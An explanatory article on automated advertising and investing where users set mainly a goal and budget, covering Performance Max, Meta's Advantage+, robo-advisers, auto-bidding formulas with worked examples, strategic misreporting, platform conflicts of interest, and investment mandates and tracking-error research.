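# Automated advertising and investing in which the user sets only a goal and a budget

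## What the user supplies and what the system decides

Some advertising and investment services ask a customer for a goal and a sum of money, then make most of the remaining decisions. An online shop tells Google that it wants sales and will spend $200 a day, and Google's software picks the websites, audience, wording and price of each ad. A saver tells an online investment service that she wants to retire in thirty years, and the service picks the funds and does the trading. Such products can be called goal-and-budget-only systems, though only to a degree, since every product on sale leaves the user some further choices. The main examples are Google's Performance Max, Advantage+ from Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), and robo-advisers, which are online services that build and manage a portfolio from a client's answers about goals and risk.

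### The ad auction and its vocabulary

When someone runs a search or scrolls through a feed, the platform auctions each ad slot before the page loads. It weights each bid by its own prediction of how that person will respond and also considers the ad's quality, so the highest bid does not always win. Suppose one shop will pay $20 for a sale and the platform puts the chance of a sale at 1 per cent, while another will pay only $8 but has a 4 per cent chance. The first bid has an expected value of 20 cents and the second 32 cents, so the second shop gets the slot if the ads are of equal quality. The main commercial argument for leaving the work to the platform is that good predictions win auctions at lower prices, and the platform can predict well because it sees every auction and knows a good deal about the people being shown the ads.

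A conversion is the action an advertiser wants from a person who saw an ad, such as the sale in this example, a phone call or a sign-up. The advertiser can assign each conversion a monetary value, called its conversion value. Cost per acquisition (CPA) is advertising spend divided by the number of conversions, and return on ad spend (ROAS) is total conversion value divided by spend. A shop that spends $1,000 and gets 50 orders of $80 each has a CPA of $20 and a ROAS of 4, or 400 per cent. The advertiser can set a target CPA or ROAS, and auto-bidding software uses the goal, budget and target to calculate a separate bid for each ad slot.

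In an older kind of campaign, a person did most of this work. A search advertiser listed keywords, the words or phrases that make an ad eligible to appear when someone's search matches them. She set a bid for each keyword, wrote the ads, and sorted ads and keywords into themed ad groups. Then she started again for the next channel, meaning a place where ads run, such as Google Search, YouTube or the Display Network of outside websites. This was laborious, but when money was spent badly, she could look for the cause in a particular keyword, website or bid.

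### Performance Max

Performance Max runs a single campaign across all of Google's channels. *Explaining Performance Max* (Rijo, 2026), a reference article on the trade news site PPC Land, lists these as Search, Shopping, YouTube, Display, Discover, Gmail, Maps and partner search sites. The advertiser supplies one or more asset groups instead of ad groups and finished ads. Each asset group is a themed bundle of headlines, descriptions, images, videos and web addresses from which the software assembles a different ad for each slot. Google requires at least three headlines of no more than 30 characters, one of them 15 or shorter, and images in two fixed shapes. If the advertiser supplies no video, the software makes one. A retailer can connect its product catalogue instead of supplying any of these assets.

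The advertiser may also describe the people it expects to buy, for instance by supplying customer data. Google calls this an audience signal, and it does not restrict who sees the ads. A maker of running shoes may upload a list of past customers who all run marathons, but the software can still spend the budget on people who don't run if it predicts that they will buy shoes. The advertiser can also supply search themes, up to 50 phrases for each asset group. These are the closest remaining equivalent to keywords, but they too are hints. In the auction they have the same priority as the looser kinds of keyword that also cover searches of similar meaning.

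Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* presents Performance Max as a complement to an advertiser's ordinary Search campaigns, and an exact keyword in a Search campaign normally takes precedence. But if the Search campaign has a limited budget or narrow targeting, Performance Max may show ads to people who searched for the advertiser's own brand, many of whom were going to buy anyway. The platform still counts their purchases as attributed conversions, which are those it credits to an ad by its own rules. They may not be incremental conversions, which would not have happened without the ad and which an advertiser can measure only by comparison with a group that did not see it. Google's remedy is for the advertiser to exclude its brand from Performance Max.

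Performance Max supports only two bidding strategies. One maximises the number of conversions, with an optional CPA target, and the other maximises total conversion value, with an optional ROAS target. Advertisers cannot set bids manually. A business with a different goal, such as taking the top place on the page when someone searches for a rival's name, can pursue it only by finding a conversion that stands in for it.

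Advertisers therefore tell the system most of what they want by choosing which actions count as conversions. If a law firm counts every completed web form, the software looks for people who fill in forms, whether or not they need a lawyer. Google lets advertisers choose which actions to count, give each a value, and set rules that adjust those values.

Most of the other controls are exclusions and switches, several of which reached advertisers only in 2025. Rijo counts five automation settings in Google's current samples for developers, covering automatic text, text for substituted landing pages, images taken from the advertiser's website, image retouching and generated YouTube videos. Another setting lets the advertiser stop the software from sending visitors to a page other than the one the advertiser chose. The advertiser can also forbid up to 25 terms and add 40 written restrictions,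 such as a ban on naming competitors. These limits matter because the automatic material can be wrong. Google warns, for example, that a generated video may feature one product while the link leads to another. Nearly all of the controls only take options away from the software, so an advertiser cannot use them to direct more of the budget to YouTube.

### Advantage+ sales campaigns

Meta's product automates the same decisions on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. The advertiser chooses sales as the objective, names the conversion (usually a purchase, which code on the shop's website reports to Meta), sets a budget and provides an ad or a product catalogue. Advantage+ Audience then looks for buyers, Advantage+ Placements chooses where the ads appear, such as in feeds, stories or short videos, and the budget tool moves money between groups of ads as results come in. The advertiser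 can set location and minimum age as strict limits, but the system treats most other information about customers as suggestions. The advertiser can also switch back to choosing the audience and placements manually.

A chain of models behind these settings selects an ad for each person. *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Andromeda as the first step, which matches a business's products to a person's interests. A second model, GEM, draws on that person's history with ads. A third, GenRecs, predicts which ad is most relevant, even when the ad is new and has little record. Meta credits improvements in ranking with 8.3 per cent more ad clicks and 15.7 per cent more conversions on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. The ranking system also serves campaigns that people set up by hand, so these figures do not measure what an advertiser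 gains by giving up manual choices.

On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, the chief financial officer, described Underneat, an online clothing brand in India that had built each campaign manually. After it moved to Advantage+ with automated audience, placements and budget, it recorded a 13 per cent incremental lift in purchases and 16 per cent more additions to shopping carts. If "incremental" has its strict sense here, the extra purchases would not have happened without the switch. However, this is the result for one customer, which Meta chose to present to investors.

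Most recently, advertisers have found the system changing the ads themselves. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, reports that the bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made. An account update had opted it in to a generative feature. The agency Exverus told the trade magazine Adweek that Meta's software had added links, translated copy and generated images from brands' own photographs, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had turned the features on. By Adweek's reading, Meta's commercial terms from 30 October 2026 make the advertiser solely responsible for what these features produce, including those that Meta switches on itself. Advertisers may therefore control the content of their ads only if they find these features and turn them off.

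### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser, such as Betterment or Wealthfront in the United States, works for one client at a time and runs no auction. The client first fills in a questionnaire about what the money is for, when she will need it, what she earns and has saved, and what she would do if her investments fell by a fifth. The service converts the answers into a risk score, usually on a short scale.

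The score selects a portfolio, typically a handful of low-cost index funds that hold shares and bonds from several parts of the world. Many services rely on mean-variance optimisation, the method that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. For a client with risk aversion λ, the software looks for the mix of funds that maximises

expected return − (λ / 2) × variance of return.

A cautious client has a high λ, so the formula penalises swings in value heavily and produces a portfolio with more bonds. The portfolio depends on the firm's estimates of future returns and on how the firm converts a few questionnaire answers into λ, and the client normally sees neither in detail.

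The software then keeps the portfolio close to its chosen mix, which is called rebalancing. If a client has $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, and shares rise by 20 per cent while bonds stay flat, she has $11,200, of which 64 per cent is in shares. The software sells $480 of shares and buys bonds to restore the 60/40 split. Most services rebalance when the mix drifts past a set threshold, using new deposits first where they can.

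In taxable accounts, some services also sell losing investments to save tax. If a fund bought for $5,000 falls to $4,000, the software sells it, records a $1,000 loss that the client can set against gains elsewhere, and immediately buys a similar fund so that her market exposure barely changes. American law disallows the loss if she buys a "substantially identical" security within 30 days before or after the sale, so the replacement usually follows a different index. Much of the tax saved is only postponed. The new fund has a cost of $4,000 for tax purposes, so if it climbs back to $5,000 and she sells, she owes tax on the $1,000 gain.

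For Performance Max, Google asks the advertiser to state its goal as a number, either a conversion value or a target. A robo-adviser instead asks the client questions in plain language and calculates a score from the answers. The client can generally overrule that score.

| System | The user must set | The user may influence | The system decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance Max | Objective; which conversions count; budget; assets or a product catalogue | CPA or ROAS target; conversion values; audience signals; search themes; exclusions; text rules; automation switches | Channel, audience, bid and ad combination for each slot; extra text, video and landing page unless switched off; how to share credit among ads |
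| Advantage+ sales campaign | Sales objective; conversion to count; budget; an ad or a product catalogue | Audience suggestions; location and age limits; placements; own creative; switches for AI edits | Who sees the ad, where and when; the split of the budget; which version runs; some edits by default |
| Robo-adviser | Deposit; answers about goal, time horizon and risk | Risk score; tax-loss selling on or off; at some firms, the choice of funds | Proposed risk score; funds and their weights; when to rebalance; which losses to take |

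### The stated end point

In *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, published by the business newsletter Stratechery in 2025, Zuckerberg said he eventually wants a business only to state its objective and connect its bank account. It would need no creative material, no description of its customers and no measurement "except to be able to read the results that we spit out". The interviewer approvingly called this the "best black box of all time".

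Earlier in the same interview, Zuckerberg described a version in which the business does not even set a budget. It names a price per outcome and pays for as many outcomes as Meta can deliver. Its spending would depend on the number of results, and Meta would find the buyers, make the ads and count the results it charges for. A shop would still see a bad enough campaign in its own takings, but it could not tell from them alone which sales the ads had caused, and it needs to know that to name a sensible price.

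Zuckerberg told Stratechery that advertisers can still limit their targeting if they really want to, and can supply their own ad material. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, also from 2025, he told John Collison, Stripe's president, that an advertiser's view of its likely customers is useful as a "hint" but should not become a constraint unless there is a reason not to sell to anyone else. He thought specialist creative firms would carry on and that a business with its own material might get better results. He defended the automated default by arguing that the software now does these jobs better than the average person who does them, which is easier to believe of a two-person shop than of a large retailer with an analytics department.

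Meta has kept moving in that direction. Hale (2026), in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, describes a platform where advertisers supply context and guidance and the system handles the rest. On the July 2026 call, Meta put the annual run rate of its end-to-end Advantage+ products (one quarter's revenue scaled up to a year) at over $75 billion. Total advertising revenue that quarter was $59.4 billion, so these products brought in a little under a third of it.

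Automated campaigns' share of Meta's advertising revenue appears to have risen only slightly. Marketing Dive reported a run rate above $60 billion for these campaigns from the October 2025 call. *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* (Rijo, 2026) puts Meta's advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $63.06 billion, up 26 per cent, which implies about $50 billion a year earlier and a share of about 30 per cent then. The comparison is rough because both run rates are rounded minimums. The creative tools have spread more widely, to nearly 10 million advertisers by the third quarter of 2026.

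None of these systems today runs on a goal and a budget alone. A Performance Max advertiser still chooses what counts as a conversion and can block brands and search terms, an Advantage+ advertiser can fix the placements, and a robo-adviser's client can reject the risk score she is given. Users have mostly given up execution, the thousands of small decisions about bids, slots and trades. One explanation is competition. If a shop's competitors use automation to buy sales more cheaply, they can outbid it, and it may have to automate too or sell less.

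Competition pushes people to hand over execution, but it is less clear whether it also pushes them to hand over the choice of goals. An advertiser whose rival uses Performance Max does not have to count newsletter sign-ups as sales. Still, platforms and robo-advisers already influence choices that seem to be the user's own. Google suggests up to three daily budgets on its campaign review page and advises that a higher one will work better. Meta wants businesses to rely only on its own count of results, and a robo-adviser assigns a number to a client's nervousness.

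## How a goal and a budget become bids

When the goal is the most conversion value for the money, a short formula gives the best bid for each ad slot. Its derivation shows what an advertiser is asking for, perhaps without meaning to, when she sets a target.

### From two limits to one bid

Take one advertiser and suppose for now that her rivals' bids stay fixed. For each slot, let v be the conversion value the platform predicts, and p the price. The advertiser has set a budget B and a target ROAS of T. The software picks the slots that

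maximise the sum of v,

subject to

sum of p ≤ B and sum of v ≥ T × sum of p.

A CPA target fits the same frame if every conversion counts as 1 and T is one divided by the target CPA.

Suppose also that the platform runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Then p is the highest rival bid, and the advertiser's own bid determines whether she wins the slot but not what she pays.

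The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each limit, which works as a charge for using up what the limit allows. Dividing the target condition by T puts both limits in dollars, so that it reads: sum of p ≤ sum of v/T. Call the multiplier on the budget λ (no relation to the λ in the robo-adviser formula) and the one on the target μ. Buying a slot adds v to the total, uses up p dollars of the budget, and changes the room left under the target by v/T − p. Its net worth is therefore

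v − λp + μ(v/T − p) = v(1 + μ/T) − p(λ + μ).

The software should buy whenever this is positive, which means whenever p is below a certain ceiling. It need not know p in advance. It can bid the ceiling itself,

bid = v(1 + μ/T) / (λ + μ),

and the auction will hand it exactly the slots that cost less. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, derived a general version for any number of such limits.

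A limit that does not bind has a multiplier of zero. If only the budget binds, the bid is v/λ, where λ is the value that one more dollar of budget would buy. If only the target binds, the bid is v(1/μ + 1/T), which is always more than v/T. Either way, the bid is a constant times the predicted value, so once the platform has its predictions, it needs only one number to set every bid in a campaign.

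Nobody knows tomorrow's slots, so the software estimates the multipliers from past data and keeps correcting them. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes a simple rule that compares each price paid with an even share of the budget per auction and raises λ when spending exceeds that share. Real platforms typically adjust the multipliers at intervals such as half an hour, according to *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou.

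The formula is optimal only if the auction is truthful, meaning that a bidder who wants to maximize profit can do no better than bid what the slot is worth to her. Second-price auctions with one slot are truthful, but in first-price auctions the winner pays her own bid, so the software has to lower its bids by an amount that depends on the competition. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, so the formula is a model of auto-bidding that does not describe every auction the software enters.

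### Five slots

Suppose five slots come up in a day.

| Slot | Value | Price | Return on this slot | Total spend so far | Total value so far | ROAS so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $10 | 3.00 | $10 | $30 | 3.00 |
| B | $24 | $12 | 2.00 | $22 | $54 | 2.45 |
| C | $40 | $25 | 1.60 | $47 | $94 | 2.00 |
| D | $15 | $12 | 1.25 | $59 | $109 | 1.85 |
| E | $9 | $9 | 1.00 | $68 | $118 | 1.74 |

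With a budget of $47 and no target, any λ between 1.25 and 1.6 gives the same result. At 1.4, the software bids $21.43, $17.14, $28.57, $10.71 and $6.43. It wins A, B and C, spends the whole budget and earns a ROAS of 2.0.

If the budget is $70 and the ROAS target is 1.8, the budget no longer binds, because all five slots together cost $68. λ is therefore zero, and only the target limits the bids. A μ of about 2.9 makes each bid 0.9 times the value: $27, $21.60, $36, $13.50 and $8.10. The software wins the first four slots for $59, at a ROAS of 1.85. It leaves $11 unspent because adding slot E would lower the total ROAS to 1.74.

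The target is an average across all the slots the software buys. If the software had applied it to each slot separately, it would have bid v/1.8 and won only A and B. At a ROAS of 1.8, slot A's $30 of value allows $16.67 of spending. A cost only $10, which leaves $6.67 of slack, and B adds another $1.33. The software spends this slack on slots that miss the target by themselves. C uses $2.78 and D uses $3.67. The remaining $1.56 is too little for E, which would need $4.

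### Average and marginal return

The advertiser's dashboard shows a ROAS of 1.85, above the target of 1.8, but the last $12 bought only $15 of value, a return of 1.25. This return on the last purchase is the marginal return, and it can be poor even when the average meets the target, as long as earlier purchases returned enough. The software followed its instructions, which were to buy as much value as possible while keeping the average return at or above 1.8.

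Whether that hurts depends on the advertiser's profit margin. Suppose the values in the table are sales, and the shop keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods. It then breaks even on a slot that returns 2.0. If the shop sets 2.0 as its target, the software would buy A, B and C, which bring in $94 of sales and $47 of margin for $47 of advertising, leaving no profit. Had the software stopped after A, or after B, the shop would have made $5. To get that result, the shop has to set a target such as 2.4, well above its break-even point.

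The advertiser can estimate her marginal return by changing a setting and comparing the results. In the example, when spending rises from $47 to $59, value rises from $94 to $109, so the marginal return is $15 divided by $12, or 1.25. In a live campaign the estimate is rough, because demand and competition shift between the two measurements. A breakdown by channel would help less than it seems to, because it gives each channel's average return rather than its marginal return. This complicates the complaints about Google's original refusal to show Performance Max results by channel.

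In *Auto-bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation*, a study from the Chinese retail group Alibaba, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) make the related point that a cost target cannot fully capture what an advertiser wants, and that two advertisers with the same target may want different bidding. They propose that the software infer the rest from each advertiser's bidding history. The advertiser would then leave part of the goal, as well as the bidding, to the software.

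### When every advertiser delegates

The explanation so far has assumed fixed prices, but in practice each price is another advertiser's bid. If that advertiser's software is also adjusting a multiplier, every change in one campaign affects the prices in others. Theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of bids in which no advertiser's software can win more value without breaking one of its limits.

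Aggarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that such an equilibrium exists under certain technical conditions. They also bounded its liquid welfare, which is the sum over advertisers of the most each would pay for the slots it won, given its budget and target. In equilibrium this sum is at least half of what a central planner could reach by assigning every slot directly.

The argument is easiest to follow with targets alone. In equilibrium, a rival wins some slots that the planner would give to another advertiser. The losing advertiser's software bid at least v/T for each of these slots, so the rival paid at least that much. The value lost on them is therefore at most the money the platform collected, which is at most the equilibrium welfare. The planner's total is at most this lost value plus the welfare on the slots where the two allocations agree, and hence at most twice the equilibrium welfare.

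The same paper contains an example in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to half, again because the limit applies to an average. In a dollar version, two advertisers each want an average of at least a dollar of value per dollar spent. The first values slot one at $11 and slot two at $90. The second values slot one at $100 and slot two at nothing. The first advertiser wins slot two for free because nobody else wants it, which leaves its software $90 of slack and lets it bid $121 for slot one. The second advertiser's software bids $100.50 and cannot go to $121 without breaking its own limit. The first advertiser therefore pays $100.50 for a slot worth $11 to it, but stays within its limit because the two slots together are worth $101 to it. The planner would have given slot one to the second advertiser, for a total value of $190 instead of $101.

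The one-half guarantee is a worst case, not an estimate of what real auctions lose. It also depends on the auction, according to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues. In a first-price auction with both budgets and targets, the guarantee can fall to 1/n, where n is the number of bidders, but it returns to one half if no advertiser values a single slot at more than its whole budget. If the measure also counts the burden on people who see the ads, a standard auction may have no guarantee. A platform that knows advertisers' values can do better than one half by adjusting bids in favour of those who value a slot most.

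The bids may also never settle, because some simple bidding rules can cycle forever when there are three bidders. Later work covered by the survey found that the one-half guarantee still holds for some common learning rules even when the bids never converge.

### The stated goal as a competitive move

These results take each advertiser's budget and target as given. But advertisers choose which numbers to enter, and they may do better by entering false ones.

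*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) gives an example with two advertisers and four slots in second-price auctions. The first advertiser has $20 and values the slots at 2.1, 40, 30 and 20. The second has $49 and values them at 1, 20, 25 and 100. If both report their true budgets, one equilibrium has the first advertiser's software bidding 0.7 times value and the second's bidding 0.91 times value. The first advertiser then wins slots one and two, worth 42.1 to it, for $19.11. If it instead reports a budget of $10, the only possible allocation gives it slots one, two and three for exactly $10. Those slots are worth 72.1 to it, about 70 per cent more than it got by reporting its true budget.

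In the example, both the better and the worse outcomes are equilibria when the first advertiser reports the true $20. The lower report rules out the worse outcome, which would cost more than $10. The result therefore depends on how one compares a report that could lead to several outcomes with a report that leads to one.

Under the strict earlier definition, an auction is safe for honest advertisers only if the worst outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best outcome of any lie. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) instead compares the worst outcomes of honesty and lying for a cautious advertiser, and the best outcomes for an optimistic one. Under either comparison, an advertiser in a second-price auction never gains by understating its cost target. Liaw and Zhu proved this for any number of advertisers if the software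 can set each bid freely, and for two advertisers if it must bid a constant multiple of value. Their theorems do not cover budgets, and in the four-slot example a cautious advertiser would still understate its budget, because the lower budget guarantees 72.1 and reporting the true one could yield only 42.1.

Users can also profit by overstating what an item is worth to them. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied software that learns from repeated auctions which bids have been profitable. Suppose that in a second-price auction one user values an item at 0.4 and her rival values it at 0.5. If both tell their software the truth, the rival wins every time. If the first user tells her software that the item is worth 1, she always wins. Her rival's software gradually stops bidding the full 0.5, because it loses whatever it bids and so learns no preference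 among its bids. The first user's average price settles near 0.27, well under her true value. Kolumbus and Nisan found no such gain in first-price auctions, where users did best by reporting their true values.

Their companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), sets auctions aside and shows how this can leave both sides worse off. Two firms each tell a software agent their production cost, and the agents then compete by choosing how much to produce. If honest reports give each firm a profit of 50, one firm can raise its profit to 56.25 by understating its cost, because its agent then produces more and the rival's agent learns to produce less. But the rival can do the same, and when both understate their costs, each earns 36 and neither gains by reporting honestly again on its own. A human manager could also threaten to overproduce, but the rival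 might not believe her, whereas software given a false cost will actually overproduce.

Advertisers can also use budgets against rivals. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, call the choice of budgets and limits a "metagame" that advertisers play above the bidding. In their simplest case, two advertisers who want the same kind of slot set only budgets, and the software spends both budgets and splits the slots in proportion to them. Against a rival with $1, a budget of $9 takes 90 per cent of the slots, but taking 99 per cent requires $99. The cost of shutting a rival out rises steeply, which limits how far such a contest goes.

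Feng and his co-authors also proved that when advertisers choose their limits strategically in first-price auctions, the outcome reaches at least half of the best possible liquid welfare if their choices are fixed, and at least a quarter if they randomise. Both guarantees require that advertisers can set budgets. If they can state only a maximum bid or a return target, the outcome can be worse by a factor that grows with the number of advertisers, because nothing protects them against an unexpectedly large bill. Mark Zuckerberg has described a similar arrangement, in which a business names a price per result and sets no budget. The finding is a worst case, but it is a reason to keep letting advertisers set a budget.

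It is doubtful that much of this applies to real advertisers. The examples have two or three players who know each other's values, while an ordinary shop does not know its rivals' budgets and competes with hundreds of bidders who hardly notice it. Alimohammadi and colleagues themselves conclude that the incentive to lie is weak when competition is intense for every slot. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) cites a 2019 test on real-world data that found very little to gain from misreporting values or budgets. Gains are more plausible in markets with few bidders, such as a few local clinics bidding for the same searches. Most advertisers have a simpler reason to state a false target. The shop with the 50 per cent margin should ask for 2.4 instead of 2.0 even if it has no strategic rivals.

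### When the seller runs the buyer's agent

Chen (2025) notes in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* that Google, Meta, Amazon and LinkedIn now both bid on the buyer's behalf and sell the ad space in their own ad systems. This creates a conflict of interest, because the buyer's agent should seek low prices while the seller earns more from high ones. A stockbroker who also owned the exchange and some of the shares on sale would have a similar conflict.

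In *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (2023), Mehta and Perlroth, both at Google, ask what a buyer should do if she does not trust the seller to keep to the announced rules. In their model, the seller announces a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell. The buyer then states either a maximum price for each conversion or a target for the average price. After seeing this, the seller may quietly change the reserve price for each slot and each buyer before the auction runs.

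In the five-slot example, the seller can overcharge the buyer more if she states ceilings than if she states a target. Suppose she states ceilings of 0.9 times value and has no budget limit. An honest second-price auction charges her $59 for slots A to D. A seller who has seen her ceilings can raise each reserve price to just below them and collect almost $98.10 for the same slots. If she states a target of 1.8 instead, the seller can collect at most $60.56 for them. Overcharging may even reduce the seller's revenue. If the seller raises the price of slot A by $3, the software can no longer buy slot D within the target, and total spending falls from $59 to $50. With a target, the seller earns more by selling more, so it has some reason to keep prices down.

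Mehta and Perlroth prove that a profit-seeking buyer who distrusts the seller does better with a target than with a ceiling. In their basic model, the two formats are equivalent when everyone trusts the seller. Distrust can therefore explain why advertisers adopt targets, even without pressure from rivals. Mehta and Perlroth also mention a simpler explanation, that targets are easier to set and check. They caution that their model covers a single encounter, whereas buyers in a real market can monitor results over time, run experiments and rely on outside audits.

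For a target to protect the buyer, the value in the ratio must also be correct, and the platform both predicts that value and counts the conversions. Suppose the platform credits its ads with an extra $20 of sales that the shop would have made anyway. At a target of 1.8, this gives the software another $11.11 of slack, enough to buy slot E. The shop's dashboard now shows a ROAS of about 2.03, but the ads have really returned 1.74. Ordinary attribution rules can cause this without anyone cheating.

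Kolumbus and Nisan suggest that when a platform's software does not serve advertisers well, another company may offer a better agent. However, an outside agent cannot place bids in Performance Max, which takes no manual bids. Outside agents can also have conflicts of interest. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (2026) analyses a middleman that alone controls which bids reach the seller and can profit by suppressing some bids and inserting its own.

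Recent engineering papers explicitly include the platform's interest in the bidding problem. Yang and colleagues start from the same maximisation as above, with a budget and cost limits, and add limits for the platform, such as a requirement that total revenue not fall below what an older bidding method would have earned. Their simulated market also has a floor price, to stop the advertisers' software from settling on low bids that would hurt the platform's revenue. They also score the results for advertisers, and a platform that ruined its customers would lose them. Still, collectively low bids would be a good outcome for an agent working only for the buyer.

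The platform can also influence bids more subtly, because the bidding can have more than one equilibrium. *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (Mou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the platform choose among them according to its own objective. In one example, three advertisers compete for ten slots. Both equilibria exhaust all three budgets, so the platform earns the same from each, but one delivers 5.2 per cent more total value to advertisers. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, choose that one. This is a benign use of the platform's power, and they point out that maximising revenue would be redundant when advertisers spend their whole budgets anyway. But moving to the higher-value equilibrium raises the first advertiser's bids by about half and cuts the second's by a third, though neither has changed its instructions.

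The most integrated designs hardly treat the bid as a separate decision. *LangBP* (2026) describes a system that sets both bids and prices for advertisers who have given a budget and a target return. Its designers tested it for seven days on a large shopping platform and counted a campaign as on target if its return came within 20 per cent of the target, so a return of 4 was close enough to a target of 5.

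## Investment mandates and benchmarks: an older form of goal-only delegation

Pension funds and university endowments have delegated investing on similar terms for decades, and many specify in writing how far a result may miss its target. The trustees of a pension fund are responsible for its money but usually hire outside managers to invest it. They give each manager a mandate, a written set of instructions with an objective, a benchmark and some limits. They judge the manager against the benchmark, which is an index or reference portfolio. A mandate for British shares might set a target of 1 percentage point a year above the FTSE All-Share index, measured over three years, and a limit of a tenth of the money in any one company. The manager chooses the shares and decides when to trade them.

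Many mandates also limit tracking error, which is the standard deviation of the difference between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's. With a tracking error of 4 percentage points, that difference is within 4 points of its average in roughly two years out of three. Ammann and Zimmermann (2001), in *Tracking Error and Tactical Asset Allocation*, note that investors often impose ranges on the portfolio's weights instead. A manager whose benchmark has 60 per cent in shares might have to keep between 55 and 65 per cent of the portfolio in shares.

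British pension funds once gave their managers much less written instruction. According to Euromoney's *Fund management*, an account of the London industry in 2001, trustees used to hand over the money, leave the manager wide discretion and meet her every quarter. They measured her against the average of other pension funds, so her safest course was to hold roughly what her rivals held. By 2001 many funds had moved to index benchmarks and to specialist managers who each ran one kind of asset.

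### Instructing someone who knows more

A manager knows more than her client about the market and about her own skill. In *Delegated Portfolio Management* (1985), Sudipto Bhattacharya and Paul Pfleiderer designed a fee that makes honesty pay. The manager forecasts a return, and her fee falls with the square of her error:

fee = a − b × (forecast − actual return)².

Suppose a manager thinks the return will be either 4 or 12 per cent, with equal odds. If she forecasts 8, her squared error is 16 either way. If she exaggerates and forecasts 12, it is 0 or 64, an average of 32, so she does best by reporting the return she expects on average. Poor forecasters lose more from a high penalty rate b, so a client can combine a high b with a high base fee a to attract skilled managers and deter the others.

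Actual mandates mostly judge portfolios instead of forecasts, and some pay the manager for beating the benchmark. Anat Admati and Pfleiderer examined such fees in *Does It All Add Up?* (1997). Let the fee be b times the portfolio's return minus c times the benchmark's, and let e stand for the mix of risks the manager would like her own pay to carry, given what she knows. She can get exactly that mix by holding

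portfolio = (e + c × benchmark) / b.

The manager cancels the deduction by holding some of the benchmark and places her own bets on top. The deduction therefore gives her no extra reason to do research and does not drive unskilled managers away. It changes what the client owns, usually not for the better, because the client ends up holding some of the benchmark whether or not it suits the client. The argument assumes that the manager can scale her positions freely, so it is weaker when a mandate bans borrowing or short selling.

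Richard Roll's *A Mean/Variance Analysis of Tracking Error* (1992) studies a manager who must beat a benchmark by a given amount on average, with as little tracking error as possible. Roll found that the manager's best deviations from the benchmark are the same whether the benchmark is good or bad. If the benchmark has more variance than necessary for its expected return, the managed portfolio has exactly the same amount of excess variance for its own expected return.

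Her bets also lean towards assets with high expected returns, which tend to be the risky ones. If σ is the benchmark's volatility (the standard deviation of its return), T the tracking error and ρ the correlation between the benchmark's return and the manager's deviations from it, then

variance of the portfolio = σ² + T² + 2ρσT.

Suppose a benchmark has a volatility of 15 points and a portfolio has a tracking error of 4 points against it. The portfolio's volatility is 15.5 points if ρ, the correlation between the benchmark's return and the portfolio's return in excess of it, is zero, and 17.3 points if ρ is 0.5. In the second case, the manager will probably beat the benchmark in a good year, but part of her gain is a reward for extra market risk that the client could have taken without her. In Roll's solution, ρ is positive whenever the benchmark has a higher expected return than the least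 risky portfolio available, as almost any share index does.

Roll suggested limiting the portfolio's beta, its sensitivity to moves in the benchmark. Jorion (2003), in *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints*, agreed that a manager bound only by tracking error ignores total risk and holds "seriously inefficient portfolios". He proposed capping total volatility as well, for instance at the benchmark's level. In the example, this forces ρ down to about −0.13, so the manager's bets must lean slightly against the market. The cap lowers expected return only a little, because portfolios with the same tracking error trace a flat ellipse when plotted by return and variance. Bertrand (2010), in *Another Look at Portfolio Optimization under Tracking-Error Constraints*, instead fixed the manager's risk aversion and let tracking error vary.

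Large funds face another difficulty because they have many managers. *Optimal Decentralized Investment Management* (2008), by Jules van Binsbergen, Michael Brandt and Ralph Koijen, models a chief investment officer who gives each manager one class of assets. The fund loses diversification because no manager considers how their holdings move with the others', and the officer does not know how much risk each manager likes to take. A well-designed benchmark can bring the managers' choices closer to what the fund needs. The less the officer knows about the managers' risk preferences, the more the fund loses by delegating and the more such a benchmark helps.

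Narrow instructions are common even though they lose diversification. *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility* (2013), by Zhiguo He and Wei Xiong, offers an explanation. When a manager may buy anything, her return is a weaker measure of how hard she worked in the market she was hired for, so it becomes more expensive to motivate her. Freedom may also tempt her into assets that usually pay a little and occasionally lose a lot. In the model, it is best to give most managers a narrow mandate with a tight tracking-error limit and to reserve freedom for exceptional talent. As a result, capital does not move to where it would earn most.

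The best-known evidence that managers respond to the measure more than to the client's interest comes from American mutual funds. In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (1997), Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison estimated how new money from investors followed past returns in growth-share funds between 1982 and 1992. New money did not rise evenly with returns, so a fund's results up to September could give it a reason to take more or less risk for the rest of the year. Comparing the shares each fund held in September and December, they found that funds changed their risk in the direction expected to bring in more money. Because each fund is compared with itself, lasting differences in style between funds cannot explain the result.

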